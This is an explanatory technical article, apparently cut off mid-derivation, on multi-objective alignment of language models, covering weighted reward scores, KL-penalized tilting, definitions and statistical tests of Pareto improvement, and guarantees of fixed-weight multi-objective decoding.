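# Pareto improvement across several language model preferences, and when dynamic weighting can guarantee it

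## Scoring responses on several objectives and steering them with weights

Multi-objective alignment means making a language model satisfy several preferences at once, for example that its answers be helpful, safe and concise. These preferences often conflict, and, as Lee, Cho and Park point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), different users want different trade-offs between them. Most methods score responses on each preference, weight the scores, and steer the model towards responses with a high weighted total. Some newer methods also change the weights while the model is writing. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) describe the alignment achieved by one such method as Pareto-improving. A Pareto improvement satisfies at least one preference better and none worse. To judge such a claim, we need to know how a weight changes the model's probabilities.

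### Generating text one token at a time

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt x and the text so far (the prefix), the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding program draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the prefix, and the model then computes a fresh distribution for the token after that. Generation ends when the draw produces a special end marker. Since each token depends on everything before it, the probability of a complete response y is a product with one factor per token:

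π0(y | x) = ∏ₜ π0(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The reference model, written π0, is the unmodified model whose probabilities a steering method adjusts. A policy, written π, is any rule for choosing tokens, adjusted or not. A decoding step can also choose a block of several tokens instead of one, as in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023), and the formulas for single tokens carry over to blocks.

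Suppose a user writes that their home Wi-Fi has stopped working, and the model has so far answered "Unplug the router for thirty seconds". In this example, only three tokens can come next, and the reference model gives probability 0.5 to a full stop, 0.25 to "and", and 0.25 to "because". The full stop leads to a short answer, "and" mostly leads to further instructions, and "because" leads to an explanation of how routers work.

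### Turning a preference into a score

An objective is a preference expressed as a score to be raised. With K objectives, numbered k = 1 to K, the score of response y to prompt x on objective k is rₖ(x, y).

Many of these scores come from reward models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and train it so that the gap between two responses' numbers predicts the human choice:

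P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

If two responses have the same score, each is equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. The formula uses only gaps, so adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a 5 for helpfulness can't be compared with a 5 for conciseness unless the two are on a common scale.

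Scores can also come from a judging model, which is a language model prompted with grading instructions. In their evaluation, Luo and colleagues had judging models grade each response from 1 to 5 on every preference, following a written rubric. This method needs no comparison data and works for any preference that someone can put into words, such as "use concise language". Judges have biases, though, and a well-known judging prompt that Lambert reprints has to instruct them to ignore response length. For some objectives, a formula is enough. Mudgal and colleagues rewarded long answers using the logarithm of a response's length divided by 1,024 tokens, and the negative of this would be a crude score for conciseness.

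Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for what people want, which limits everything built on it. Theorems about the objectives apply only to the scores. If the helpfulness score rises because the reward model scores bullet points too highly, the theorem still holds, but the user is no better off.

### Weights and the weighted sum

Weights are non-negative numbers w₁, …, w_K, one per objective, that sum to 1. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding gives the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarization:

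s(x, y) = w₁ r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

Helpfulness and conciseness are two objectives that conflict in practice. Lambert observes that training on human preferences tends to make responses longer, and that people's general preferences tend to go along with length. For example, a long answer to the Wi-Fi question might score 8 for helpfulness and 3 for conciseness, while a short answer scores 5 and 7. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on conciseness, the long answer gets 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 and the short one gets 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.6, so the long answer wins. With equal weights, the same answers get 5.5 and 6, so the short one wins. They tie when the weight on helpfulness is 4/7, or about 0.57.

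The scale of the scores matters too. If someone multiplied all conciseness scores by 10, the short answer would win even with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, by 24.5 to 14.6. Equal weights therefore do not mean equal importance when one score varies more widely than the other. Adding a constant to every conciseness score would not change the ranking, because it raises both weighted sums by the same amount.

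### Scoring an unfinished response

A reward model of this kind scores complete responses, but decoding requires choosing tokens before the response is complete. The standard solution is to score a partial response by the average reward it would receive if the reference model finished it.

The value Vₖ of a prefix is the expected final score on objective k when π0 writes the rest. The action value Qₖ of a next token z is the expected final score when z comes next and π0 writes the rest after that. It is simply the value of the prefix with z added, as Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues note in *MAVIS* (2025). The advantage is the difference between them:

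Aₖ(z) = Qₖ(z) − Vₖ

A positive advantage means that the token leads to a higher final score than the reference model would reach on average from the same prefix. Made-up numbers for the Wi-Fi prefix could look like this:

| Next token | π0 | Q, helpfulness | Q, conciseness | A, helpfulness | A, conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.50 | 5 | 8 | −1 | +2 |
| "and" | 0.25 | 8 | 5 | +2 | −1 |
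| "because" | 0.25 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The value for helpfulness is the average of the action values under π0, which is 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 6. The value for conciseness is 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 3, which is also 6. The advantages on each objective average to zero under π0. This holds for any action values, and Mudgal and colleagues derive it from the definition, since the reference model has no advantage over itself. A policy can gain on an objective only by moving probability towards tokens with higher advantage on it.

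There are too many possible continuations to compute these averages exactly. They can be estimated by having π0 finish the response many times and averaging the scores, but doing that for every candidate token is slow. Mudgal and colleagues instead train a separate model to predict the final score from the prefix. In one of their two variants, it learns from responses that the reference model generated. The predictions have errors, so a guarantee that holds for true action values holds for estimated ones only to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

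Expectations have one property that makes reweighting cheap. The expected value of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expected values, so the weighted score of a next token is just

s(z) = w₁ Q₁(z) + … + w_K Q_K(z)

With one value model per objective, a change of weights needs no new training. The program multiplies the same K numbers by different weights.

### The KL penalty and the tilt

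The simplest way to use s(z) would be to pick the token with the highest weighted score every time. This goes wrong because the scores are proxies. Lambert lists what happens when optimization against a reward model goes too far: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters. Steering methods therefore charge a price for leaving the reference model. The usual price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

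KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ_z π(z) log(π(z) / π0(z))

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it becomes large when π puts a lot of probability on tokens that are rare under π0. At one decoding step, the policy should then maximize

λ Σ_z π(z) s(z) − KL(π ‖ π0)

where the strength λ sets how much the score counts against the penalty. (Many authors put a coefficient β on the penalty instead. The two conventions describe the same problem, with λ = 1/β.)

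This maximization has an exact solution, and a short derivation finds it. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(λ s(z)) and dividing by the total Z, so that the results sum to 1:

π_tilt(z) = π0(z) exp(λ s(z)) / Z

Taking logarithms gives λ s(z) = log π_tilt(z) − log π0(z) + log Z. Put this in place of λ s(z) in the quantity to be maximized. The terms in log π0 cancel, and what remains is

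log Z − KL(π ‖ π_tilt)

The policy π appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the only maximum is at π = π_tilt. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the general result with a very similar argument that uses no calculus. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) states it for the case that matters here, with a weighted sum of values in the exponent.

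This operation is called a tilt. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as adding the weighted reward to each token's log-probability, then converting the results back to probabilities.

Now for the three tokens. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on conciseness, the weighted scores are 5.9 for the full stop, 7.1 for "and", and 5.1 for "because". It is easier to subtract the weighted value of the prefix, 6, from each. This leaves the weighted advantages −0.1, 1.1 and −0.9, and it cannot affect the result, because it divides every term by the same factor and the normalization removes it. Tilting by Q and tilting by A are the same thing. At λ = 1 the exponentials are 0.905, 3.004 and 0.407. Multiplied by the reference probabilities they become 0.452, 0.751 and 0.102, which add up to 1.305. Dividing by that total gives the second column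 of figures in this table, next to two other settings:

| Next token | π0 | Weights 0.7 / 0.3, λ = 1 | Weights 0.7 / 0.3, λ = 0.5 | Weights 0.3 / 0.7, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 50% | 34.7% | 44.5% | 85.4% |
| "and" | 25% | 57.5% | 40.6% | 12.9% |
| "because" | 25% | 7.8% | 14.9% | 1.7% |

The weights set the direction of the change and λ sets its size. At λ = 0, the tilted model is the same as the reference model, and as λ grows, probability concentrates on the token with the highest weighted score.

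In this example, the KL penalty makes the tilt better than always choosing "and". At weights 0.7 and 0.3 and λ = 1, the tilt raises the expected weighted score by 0.53 and incurs a KL penalty of 0.26, for a net gain of 0.27. Always choosing "and" would raise the weighted score by 1.1 but incur a KL penalty of 1.39, for a net loss of 0.29 relative to the reference model.

Under that same tilt, expected helpfulness rises by 0.80 and expected conciseness falls by 0.12. This step is therefore not a Pareto improvement on the reference model, even though it raises the weighted sum.

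Working systems approximate the tilt. Carleton and colleagues compute values only for the tokens with the highest reference probabilities. Son and colleagues draw a few candidate blocks from π0 and keep the one with the highest weighted value. Using V and Q is itself a more basic approximation, because they are based on π0 writing the rest of the response, but the steered policy will write it.

### Where the weights act

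Developers can use the weights in training by fixing w and adjusting the model's parameters until its responses score well on that weighted sum, usually with a KL penalty as above. Lee and colleagues point out that every new choice of weights then needs a separate training run and a separate copy of the model. Developers can also change the weights during training, from one parameter update to the next.

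The weights can be chosen when a prompt arrives. Lee and colleagues train a single model on many weightings and write the weights into the prompt in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) likewise treats the response as depending on both the prompt and the weights. Different prompts can then get different weights, but the weights stay fixed throughout each response.

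Finally, the weights can act on the token probabilities at each decoding step. Some methods keep the weights constant throughout decoding. Carleton and colleagues apply the user's weights unchanged at every token, and *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses fixed weights to mix the predictions of several models, each tuned for one objective. Other methods vary the weights with the prefix. Son and colleagues recompute them for every block to favour whichever objectives are doing worst, and Luo and colleagues adjust the user's initial weights based on the text already written.

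The question of guaranteed Pareto improvement mainly concerns weights that vary with the prefix, since only they can adapt to the response so far. This dynamic weighting also makes the question harder, because the tilt at the fifth token and the tilt at the fiftieth may favor different weighted sums of the objectives, whereas constant weights favor the same sum at every step. Improving each sum at its own step does not by itself improve any single objective by the end of the response.

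## What counts as a Pareto improvement and how to test for one

A step that raises the weighted sum can still lower one of the objectives, as the tilt lowered conciseness in the Wi-Fi example. A Pareto improvement lowers none of them. The term is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who around 1900 studied allocations of goods in which nobody could become better off without somebody else becoming worse off.

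### Dominance, optimality and the front

Let Jₖ(π) be the expected score of policy π on objective k. Policy π dominates policy π′ if

Jₖ(π) ≥ Jₖ(π′) for every k, and Jₖ(π) > Jₖ(π′) for at least one k

Replacing π′ with π is then a Pareto improvement over the baseline π′. Two policies, or two single responses, are incomparable if each scores higher than the other on some objective. The long answer to the Wi-Fi question (8 for helpfulness, 3 for conciseness) and the short one (5 and 7) are incomparable, so their ranking depended on the weights. Dominance does not depend on weights, and the objectives don't need a common scale, because rescaling one objective's scores does not change which policies dominate which.

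A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of scores that the Pareto-optimal policies achieve. Whether a policy is optimal depends on which others are available, so a policy can be optimal among all mixtures of three models and still score worse than a fourth model on every objective.

Nobody can compute the true front for a real language model, since that would mean searching through every possible rule for choosing tokens. The "Pareto fronts" in published plots show only the settings that researchers tried. *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) calls such a collection an approximation set. The definition requires only that no point in the set dominates another, so a collection of poor results can qualify.

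### Improvement, optimality and range

A system can improve on a baseline, lie on the Pareto front, or offer a useful range of trade-offs, and none of these implies another, though papers on multi-objective alignment often conflate them. Suppose the baseline scores 5 on both objectives, and the best available policies score either 7 and 7 or 9 and 4. Moving to a policy that scores 6 and 6 is a Pareto improvement, but that policy is not Pareto-optimal because the one with 7 and 7 dominates it. The policy with 9 and 4 is Pareto-optimal, but it is not a Pareto improvement on the baseline because the second objective drops from 5 to 4. If all of a system's settings score within a tenth of a point of 7 and 7, they may all lie on the front and still give the user almost no choice of trade-offs.

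Researchers sometimes confuse Pareto improvement with Pareto optimality. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of responses in which each response is better on one objective. A language model then writes further responses, and the method keeps one that outscores both originals on every objective. The paper calls this response Pareto-optimal. By the standard definition, it is a Pareto improvement on the two originals but may not be optimal, because another response could dominate it.

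In the same paper, Li and colleagues trained models on data in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of response pairs had conflicting labels, meaning that different objectives favored different responses. Fewer conflicts generally gave higher fronts, but they narrowed the range of scores a user could reach by changing the weights.

### The baseline, the objectives and the unit

A claim of Pareto improvement is incomplete without a baseline, a list of objectives and a unit of comparison. A 2024 experiment by Shi and colleagues illustrates the choice of baseline. They used fixed weights to mix the next-token predictions of three TÜLU models, one tuned for coding, one for safety and one for general answer quality. The table lists the weights in that order. The tests were BBH (reasoning puzzles), GSM (school mathematics), Toxigen (the percentage of toxic responses) and Codex (the percentage of programming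 problems solved at the first attempt).

| System | BBH | GSM | Toxigen (lower is better) | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.68 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General-quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Mix, 0.75 / 0.1 / 0.15 | 52.96 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.12 |
| Mix, 0.57 / 0.1 / 0.33 | 55 | 49 | 0.63 | 35.37 |
| Mix, 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 55.74 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 21.95 |

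The first mix beats the coding model on all four tests, so on these figures it is a Pareto improvement over that model. It is not a Pareto improvement over the general-quality model, which scores 49.5 on GSM against the mix's 44, or over the safety model, which does better on GSM and Toxigen. The mix with almost equal weights scores 21.95 on Codex, below all three component models, but has the highest BBH score in the table. A mixture's score can therefore lie well outside the range of its components' scores, in either direction.

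Shi and colleagues also mixed just the coding and safety models. One of those mixes scored 55 on BBH, 48.5 on GSM, 0 on Toxigen and 28.66 on Codex. It is a Pareto improvement on the safety model because it matches that model on Toxigen and beats it on the other three tests. It is not a Pareto improvement on the coding model because it scores 13 points lower on Codex.

The right baseline depends on the decision being made. For a company that already runs the coding model, the baseline is that model. For a researcher who says that a new decoding method is worth the extra computation, it should be the best alternative that needs little computation, such as writing the preferences into the prompt, rather than the unmodified reference model, which is much easier to beat.

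The list of objectives matters just as much, since a system can improve on the listed objectives by getting worse at an unlisted one. Luo and colleagues tested an existing decoding method called OPAD on the model Llama-3.1-8B. OPAD raised the judge's average score on the listed preferences from 3.36 to 4.03 out of 5, but the judge's score for how well the responses dealt with the user's original request fell from 4.08 to 3.58. If that objective is added to the list, the apparent success becomes a trade-off.

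Splitting an objective can have the same effect. *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a 2023 comparison of instruction-tuned models, includes Toxigen results for 14 groups of people. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives GPT-4 an overall toxicity rate of 10.6% and ChatGPT 27.7%. GPT-4 has the lower rate for twelve groups and ties for one, but for prompts about Asian people its rate is 6%, against 2% for ChatGPT. If toxicity is one objective, GPT-4 improves on ChatGPT. If each group counts separately, it does not, at least on the raw figures. (A gap that small could be chance. All these rates are whole percentages, which would fit 100 prompts per group, and then the gap is four responses.)

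The unit can be a single sampled response, the expected score for each prompt, or the average over all prompts. Single responses make an impossible standard. Even a model compared with itself would fail, because two random draws rarely get the same scores and the later one will often be worse on something. Expected scores remove this randomness, but averaging them over prompts can hide losses. Here is a made-up example with two prompts:

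| | Baseline: helpfulness, conciseness | New system: helpfulness, conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi question | 5, 5 | 8, 7 |
| Tax question | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Average | 5, 5 | 6, 5.5 |

Both averages rise, so the new system is a Pareto improvement on average, but people who ask the tax question get a worse answer on both objectives. The result also depends on how common each question is. If only a quarter of users asked about Wi-Fi, average helpfulness would stay at 5 and average conciseness would fall to 4.75. An improvement on every prompt holds for any mix of prompts, so it is a far stronger claim than an improvement on average.

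In some evaluations, the list of objectives changes with the prompt. The main dataset used by Luo and colleagues has 945 queries, each with four preferences from a pool of 107. A mean score across queries combines many different objectives, and each preference appears with only about 35 queries on average.

### What the usual metrics miss

Most papers summarize their results with a few numbers, which can all improve even when the change isn't a Pareto improvement. For example, a response might score 2 and 5 on two objectives, each graded from 1 to 5, while a new system's response to the same prompt scores 4 and 4. The average rises from 3.5 to 4, and the lowest score rises from 2 to 4. The new response also scores at least 3 on both objectives, which the old one didn't, and it wins a comparison of lowest scores. These four common metrics all improve, although the score on the second objective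 falls from 5 to 4.

The average score is the easiest to interpret. If it falls, at least one objective must have fallen, but if it rises, we know only that at least one objective rose. Shi and colleagues report a 12.8% overall gain from their method over rewarded soups, a method that averages the parameters of the component models instead of mixing their predictions. That figure is for equal weights on three objectives:

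| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing predictions | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Helpfulness is 0.34 lower. The percentage gain also depends on where the reward scale puts zero, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would shrink the gain from 12.8% to 3.6%.

The worst score is the lowest of a response's scores, and Luo and colleagues average it over all responses. It reveals a neglected preference that a good average would hide. But it doesn't detect losses on other objectives whose scores stay above the minimum, and it makes sense only if all the scores share a scale. It can also move in the opposite direction from the average. In one comparison, a change to how MATO adds up its internal scores raised the average by 0.085 and lowered the worst score by 0.04.

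Luo and colleagues' all-preference match rate is the share of responses that score at least 3 out of 5 on every preference. It changes only when a score crosses that threshold, so a system could lower every score from 5 to 3 and keep a match rate of 100%.

Son and colleagues use a worst-case win rate, which counts a win when the new response's lowest reward is higher than the lowest reward of the reference model's response. A response with rewards of 3 and 3 therefore beats one with 2 and 9. The two lowest rewards can belong to different objectives, so a win can mean that one response's safety score is higher than the other's helpfulness score. The metric can also fail to count Pareto improvements. Going from rewards of 2 and 5 to 2 and 9 is a Pareto improvement, but it isn't a win because the lowest reward hasn't changed.

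Hypervolume measures a whole set of settings. With two objectives, it is the area that the settings dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. For example, with (0, 0) as the reference point, two settings that score (3, 1) and (1, 3) cover rectangles of area 3 each. The rectangles overlap in a square of area 1, so the hypervolume is 5. Replacing (3, 1) with (4, 0.9) gives rectangles of area 3.6 and 3 that overlap in an area of 0.9, which raises the hypervolume to 5.7. But nothing in the new set dominates (3, 1), and a user who needs at least 3 on the first objective and 1 on the second has lost the only setting that worked.

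The reference point can even determine which set has the larger area. Measured from (0, 0.8), the old set has an area of 2.6 and the new one 2.5. The choice of reference point is arbitrary because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary.

Zitzler and colleagues prove that no measure that gives each set a single number, and no finite combination of such measures, can show whether one set is better than another. They count set A as better than set B if, for every point in B, A has a point that is at least as good on every objective, and the two sets are not the same. Most of the measures they reviewed can show at most that A is not worse than B, so the two may still be incomparable. Measures that take both sets as input can show whether A is better.

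Plotting two fronts together lets readers compare them by eye and preserves more information than any single number. But one front can lie above another without every setting improving on its counterpart. Shi and colleagues describe the front from their method, which mixes predictions, as generally lying over that of rewarded soups. They tested ten weightings that put some weight on each of helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. At all ten, their method scores higher than rewarded soups on harmlessness and humor but lower on helpfulness. Even when compared across different weightings, none of these settings of either method dominates any of the other's. A surface drawn through such points also passes through combinations of scores that nobody has measured.

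### A test that covers every objective

The definition of a Pareto improvement has a condition for each objective, so a test needs one too. The evaluators should fix the baseline, objectives, unit and judge before they see any results. They then run both systems on the same n prompts and, for each prompt and objective, subtract the baseline's score from the new system's. If dₖ is the average difference on objective k and sₖ is the standard deviation of the differences, a 95% lower confidence bound on the true average difference is approximately

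Lₖ = dₖ − 1.645 sₖ / √n

If the claim is that every objective improved, every Lₖ must be above zero.

Usually the claim is only that some objectives improved and the rest got no worse. Failing to find a significant drop doesn't establish "no worse", because a small or noisy test can miss a real drop. Requiring the lower confidence bound Lₖ to be above zero is too strict, since an objective that truly stayed the same would pass only 5% of the time. Drug trials use a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that would not matter in practice. With a margin of εₖ, objective k passes if Lₖ is above −εₖ. To show an improvement, at least one objective must also have a lower bound above zero.

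A system must meet all the conditions at once, so the "no worse" tests need no correction for multiple testing. If some objective really did fall by its margin or more, the system can pass overall only by passing that objective's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But any of the K objectives could meet the improvement requirement by luck, so evaluators should either name in advance the objective that is supposed to improve or use a stricter bound.

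For example, suppose that over 400 prompts helpfulness rises by 0.30 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, and conciseness falls by 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The lower bound for helpfulness is 0.18, which is a clear improvement. The lower bound for conciseness is −0.12, which fails because a margin of 0.1 allows nothing below −0.1. With 900 prompts and the same averages and standard deviations, the bound for conciseness would be −0.09 and the system would pass. This would show a Pareto improvement only up to a tolerance of 0.1. The claim should state that tolerance, because ten successive updates that each lose just under 0.1 would together lose almost a full point.

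The TÜLU mix that beat the coding model on all four tests shows how hard this standard is to meet. Its scores are consistent with test sets of 1,080 BBH questions, 200 GSM questions and 164 Codex programming problems (45.12%, for example, is 74 out of 164). If the coding model was tested on the same number of questions, and its results are independent of the mix's, the lower bounds on the gains are about +0.3 points for BBH, +3.0 for GSM and −5.6 for Codex. The drop in toxicity is large enough to pass with a few hundred prompts. The 3.4-point gain on Codex could easily be chance, so the four wins do not yet establish a Pareto improvement, even over the most favorable baseline. Comparing the two models problem by problem would probably tighten the bounds, since models tend to fail on the same hard problems.

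Requiring every test to pass also makes real improvements easier to miss. Suppose a system improves four objectives, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting its improvement. If the tests are independent, all four pass with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. With ten objectives, the figure is 11%. To have an 80% chance of passing all four, each test needs a 95% chance of detecting its improvement, which takes about 1.7 times as many prompts. Conflicting objectives can lower this probability further, because sampling errors can push their tests in opposite directions. If the sampled responses happen to be long, for example, the tests may overestimate helpfulness and underestimate conciseness. In the worst case, the chance of passing all four is only 20%.

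Existing evaluations vary a lot in size. Shi and colleagues scored 2,000 prompts in their experiment on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, but only 200 in their safety experiment. If scores are equally variable, the smaller sample makes the uncertainty about three times as large. Testing for an improvement on every prompt would take far more sampling, because each prompt would need many responses from both systems. A practical compromise is to divide the prompts into groups, such as medical or legal questions, and apply the test to each group.

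None of this corrects for a bad judge. A confidence bound accounts for random variation in which prompts and responses were drawn, but if the judge is biased, adding prompts only makes the biased estimate more precise. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the same systems. The two judges mostly agreed on the ranking but disagreed on whether OPAD improves on simply writing the preferences into the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, OPAD had a higher match rate than prompting under GPT-4o (68% against 66%) but a lower one under Claude (39% against 42%). The judges' absolute scores also differed widely, so the strictness of a threshold such as "at least 3 out of 5" depends on the judge.

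The risk is greatest when the judge is the same score that the system was built to raise. On a dataset of safety questions, Li and colleagues selected "Pareto-optimal" responses that all improved on the originals in both helpfulness and harmlessness, according to scores computed from their own trained models. A separate reward model rated the selected responses higher than the originals on harmlessness but 0.4 lower on helpfulness. Evaluators can reduce this risk by requiring the result to hold under a second judge that was not used to build the system, though this doubles the number of tests that have to pass.

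## What fixed weights guarantee

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues used for the TÜLU mixtures, keeps the same weights for the whole response. Their theorems about MOD are a good guide to what fixed weights can and cannot guarantee.

### How multi-objective decoding works

MOD needs one tuned model per objective. Developers make K copies of the reference model and tune copy k to maximize λ times its expected score on objective k, minus the KL penalty. Call the result πₖ. At each decoding step, all K models compute next-token probabilities from the same prompt and prefix. The program raises model k's probability for each token to the power wₖ, multiplies the results, and picks the token z with the highest product:

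π₁(z)^w₁ × π₂(z)^w₂ × … × π_K(z)^w_K

In logarithms, this is a weighted average of the models' log-probabilities. Changing the weights requires no new training, and decoding requires no reward models, but all K tuned models must run at every step.

To see why multiplication is the right operation, consider whole responses instead of tokens. The tilt formula applies to them too, so a perfectly tuned model satisfies

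πₖ(y | x) = π0(y | x) exp(λ rₖ(x, y)) / Zₖ

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

λ rₖ(x, y) = log(πₖ(y | x) / π0(y | x)) + log Zₖ

Comparing a tuned model with the reference model therefore recovers the score behind the tuning, up to a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The best policy for the weighted sum under the KL penalty is the tilt of π0 by w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K. Substituting the recovered scores gives

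π_w(y | x) ∝ π0(y | x) ∏ₖ (πₖ(y | x) / π0(y | x))^wₖ = ∏ₖ πₖ(y | x)^wₖ

The reference model cancels because the weights sum to 1, and the constants disappear when the probabilities are normalized.

The Wi-Fi example confirms this. Treat its three continuations as complete responses, with the action values as their final scores, and set λ = 1:

| Response | π0 | Tuned for helpfulness | Tuned for conciseness | Product with weights 0.7 / 0.3, normalized |
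|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 50% | 8.1% | 97.3% | 34.7% |
| "and" | 25% | 81.0% | 2.4% | 57.5% |
| "because" | 25% | 11.0% | 0.3% | 7.8% |

The last column is the same distribution that came from tilting π0 by the scores directly.

Shi and colleagues also prove that if a response has the highest product, no other response with an equal or higher weighted score is more probable under π0. Finding that response would mean searching through all of them. MOD instead chooses one token at a time, and it can miss the best response because it ignores how much the models' probabilities will differ later. Suppose two tuned models both give a first token A probability 0.6 and a first token B probability 0.4. After A there are two possible endings. One model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After B, both models give the same ending probability 1. With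 equal weights, MOD picks A. Either ending then contributes √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the whole response has a product of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while the response that starts with B has a product of 0.4.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that token-level decoding may degrade performance and that their analysis is tabular, meaning it treats a policy as a table with a separate, freely adjustable probability for each response. Real networks share parameters across responses, so they can't adjust each probability on its own.

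If tuning and decoding were both exact, MOD would match a model retrained on the weighted sum. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, MOD generally had a better Pareto front than the retrained models for summary quality and faithfulness, but it did worse than them when balancing harmlessness against humor. So neither method reliably reaches the theoretical optimum.

### What the tuned models must preserve

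MOD uses the tuned models but not the scores, so those models must preserve enough information about the scores. Whether they do depends on the penalty used in tuning. The KL divergence belongs to a family of penalties of the form Σ_y π0(y) f(π(y) / π0(y)), where f is a convex function. For KL, f(u) = u log u, whose slope goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero. A function with this property is called a barrier. Every response that was possible under π0 stays possible after tuning, because removing the last of its probability would raise the penalty by more than it could improve the expected score.

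Without a barrier, tuning can erase the information that MOD needs. Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses and no penalty at all:

| Response | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| y₂ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model tuned for objective 1 always writes y₁, and the model tuned for objective 2 always writes y₂. With equal weights, the best response is y₄. If y₃ and y₄ swapped scores, the best response would be y₃, but the tuned models would not change, so no method that uses only the tuned models can find the best response in both cases. With a KL penalty and λ = 1, tuning would raise the probability of y₄ relative to y₃ in both models by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.65, and multiplying the models' probabilities would preserve this shift toward y₄.

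The general theorem covers every non-barrier penalty in this family, including total variation and chi-squared. Under these penalties, for any algorithm that combines tuned models, scores can be chosen so that its weighted sum falls short of another policy's by an arbitrarily large amount.

Averaging parameters, as rewarded soups does, requires running only one model, but the result is optimal only if the best policy for the weighted sum is among the averages of the tuned models. Shi and colleagues prove that this condition sometimes fails, even with a KL penalty.

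The counterexample has three responses that are equally likely under π0 and three objectives, each of which scores its own response 1 and the others 0. Averaging scales both of the network's layers, so shares of a₁, a₂ and a₃ produce outputs of a₁², a₂² and a₃², which the network then converts into probabilities. For weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 and λ = 1, the optimal policy needs outputs of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some t ≥ 0. The shares would have to be the square roots of these outputs, which add up to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3) ≈ 1.39. Shares must add up to 1, so no average produces the optimal policy.

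The theorem shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are. If the tuned models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging parameters is the same as MOD. But two networks can behave identically and still average badly. For example, reversing the signs of both the query and key matrices in an attention layer doesn't change their product, so the network behaves the same. But averaging the reversed matrices with the originals cancels them out. When Shi and colleagues reversed these signs in the last two layers of one of two T5 models, parameter averaging performed noticeably worse.

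### How errors in the tuned models affect the result

In practice, tuning produces only an approximation πₖ to the ideal model pₖ. Let V be λ times a policy's expected weighted score minus its KL penalty, and let V* be the highest possible value. Shi and colleagues prove that sampling from the normalized product of the tuned models gives

V* − V ≤ 2 exp(C) L

L is the largest gap between log pₖ(y | x) and log πₖ(y | x) for any objective, prompt and response. C is an upper limit on how far tuning moves the models from π0, measured by KL(π0 ‖ πₖ) and KL(π0 ‖ pₖ). Shi and colleagues treat C as a small constant because developers usually stop tuning early. If C isn't small, the bound becomes useless, since exp(C) is 2.7 at C = 1 but about 22,000 at C = 10.

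The factor exp(C) is unnecessary. Each tuned model's log-probability for a response is within L of the ideal, so their weighted average is too. The normalizing totals then differ by a factor of at most exp(L). Together, these two errors change the log-probability of any response by at most 2L. The gap V* − V equals the KL divergence of the actual mixture from the ideal one, which is an average of these changes, so V* − V ≤ 2L.

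Even this tighter bound is useful only if the log-probabilities are very accurate, because L is the worst error over whole responses. If a model's log-probabilities are off by 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, a 200-token response has an error of 2 and the bound is 4. In the Wi-Fi example, the ideal policy's V is only 0.27 higher than the reference model's, so a bound of 4 would allow the mixture to be much worse than π0. The bound also covers only the weighted sum, not the additional error from choosing one token at a time.

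### The weighted sum cannot fall, but an objective can

Suppose now that everything is exact. The policy π_w maximizes λ times the expected weighted sum minus the KL penalty. The reference model is one of the policies it competes with, and its penalty is zero. So

λ Σₖ wₖ Jₖ(π_w) − KL(π_w ‖ π0) ≥ λ Σₖ wₖ Jₖ(π0)

and therefore

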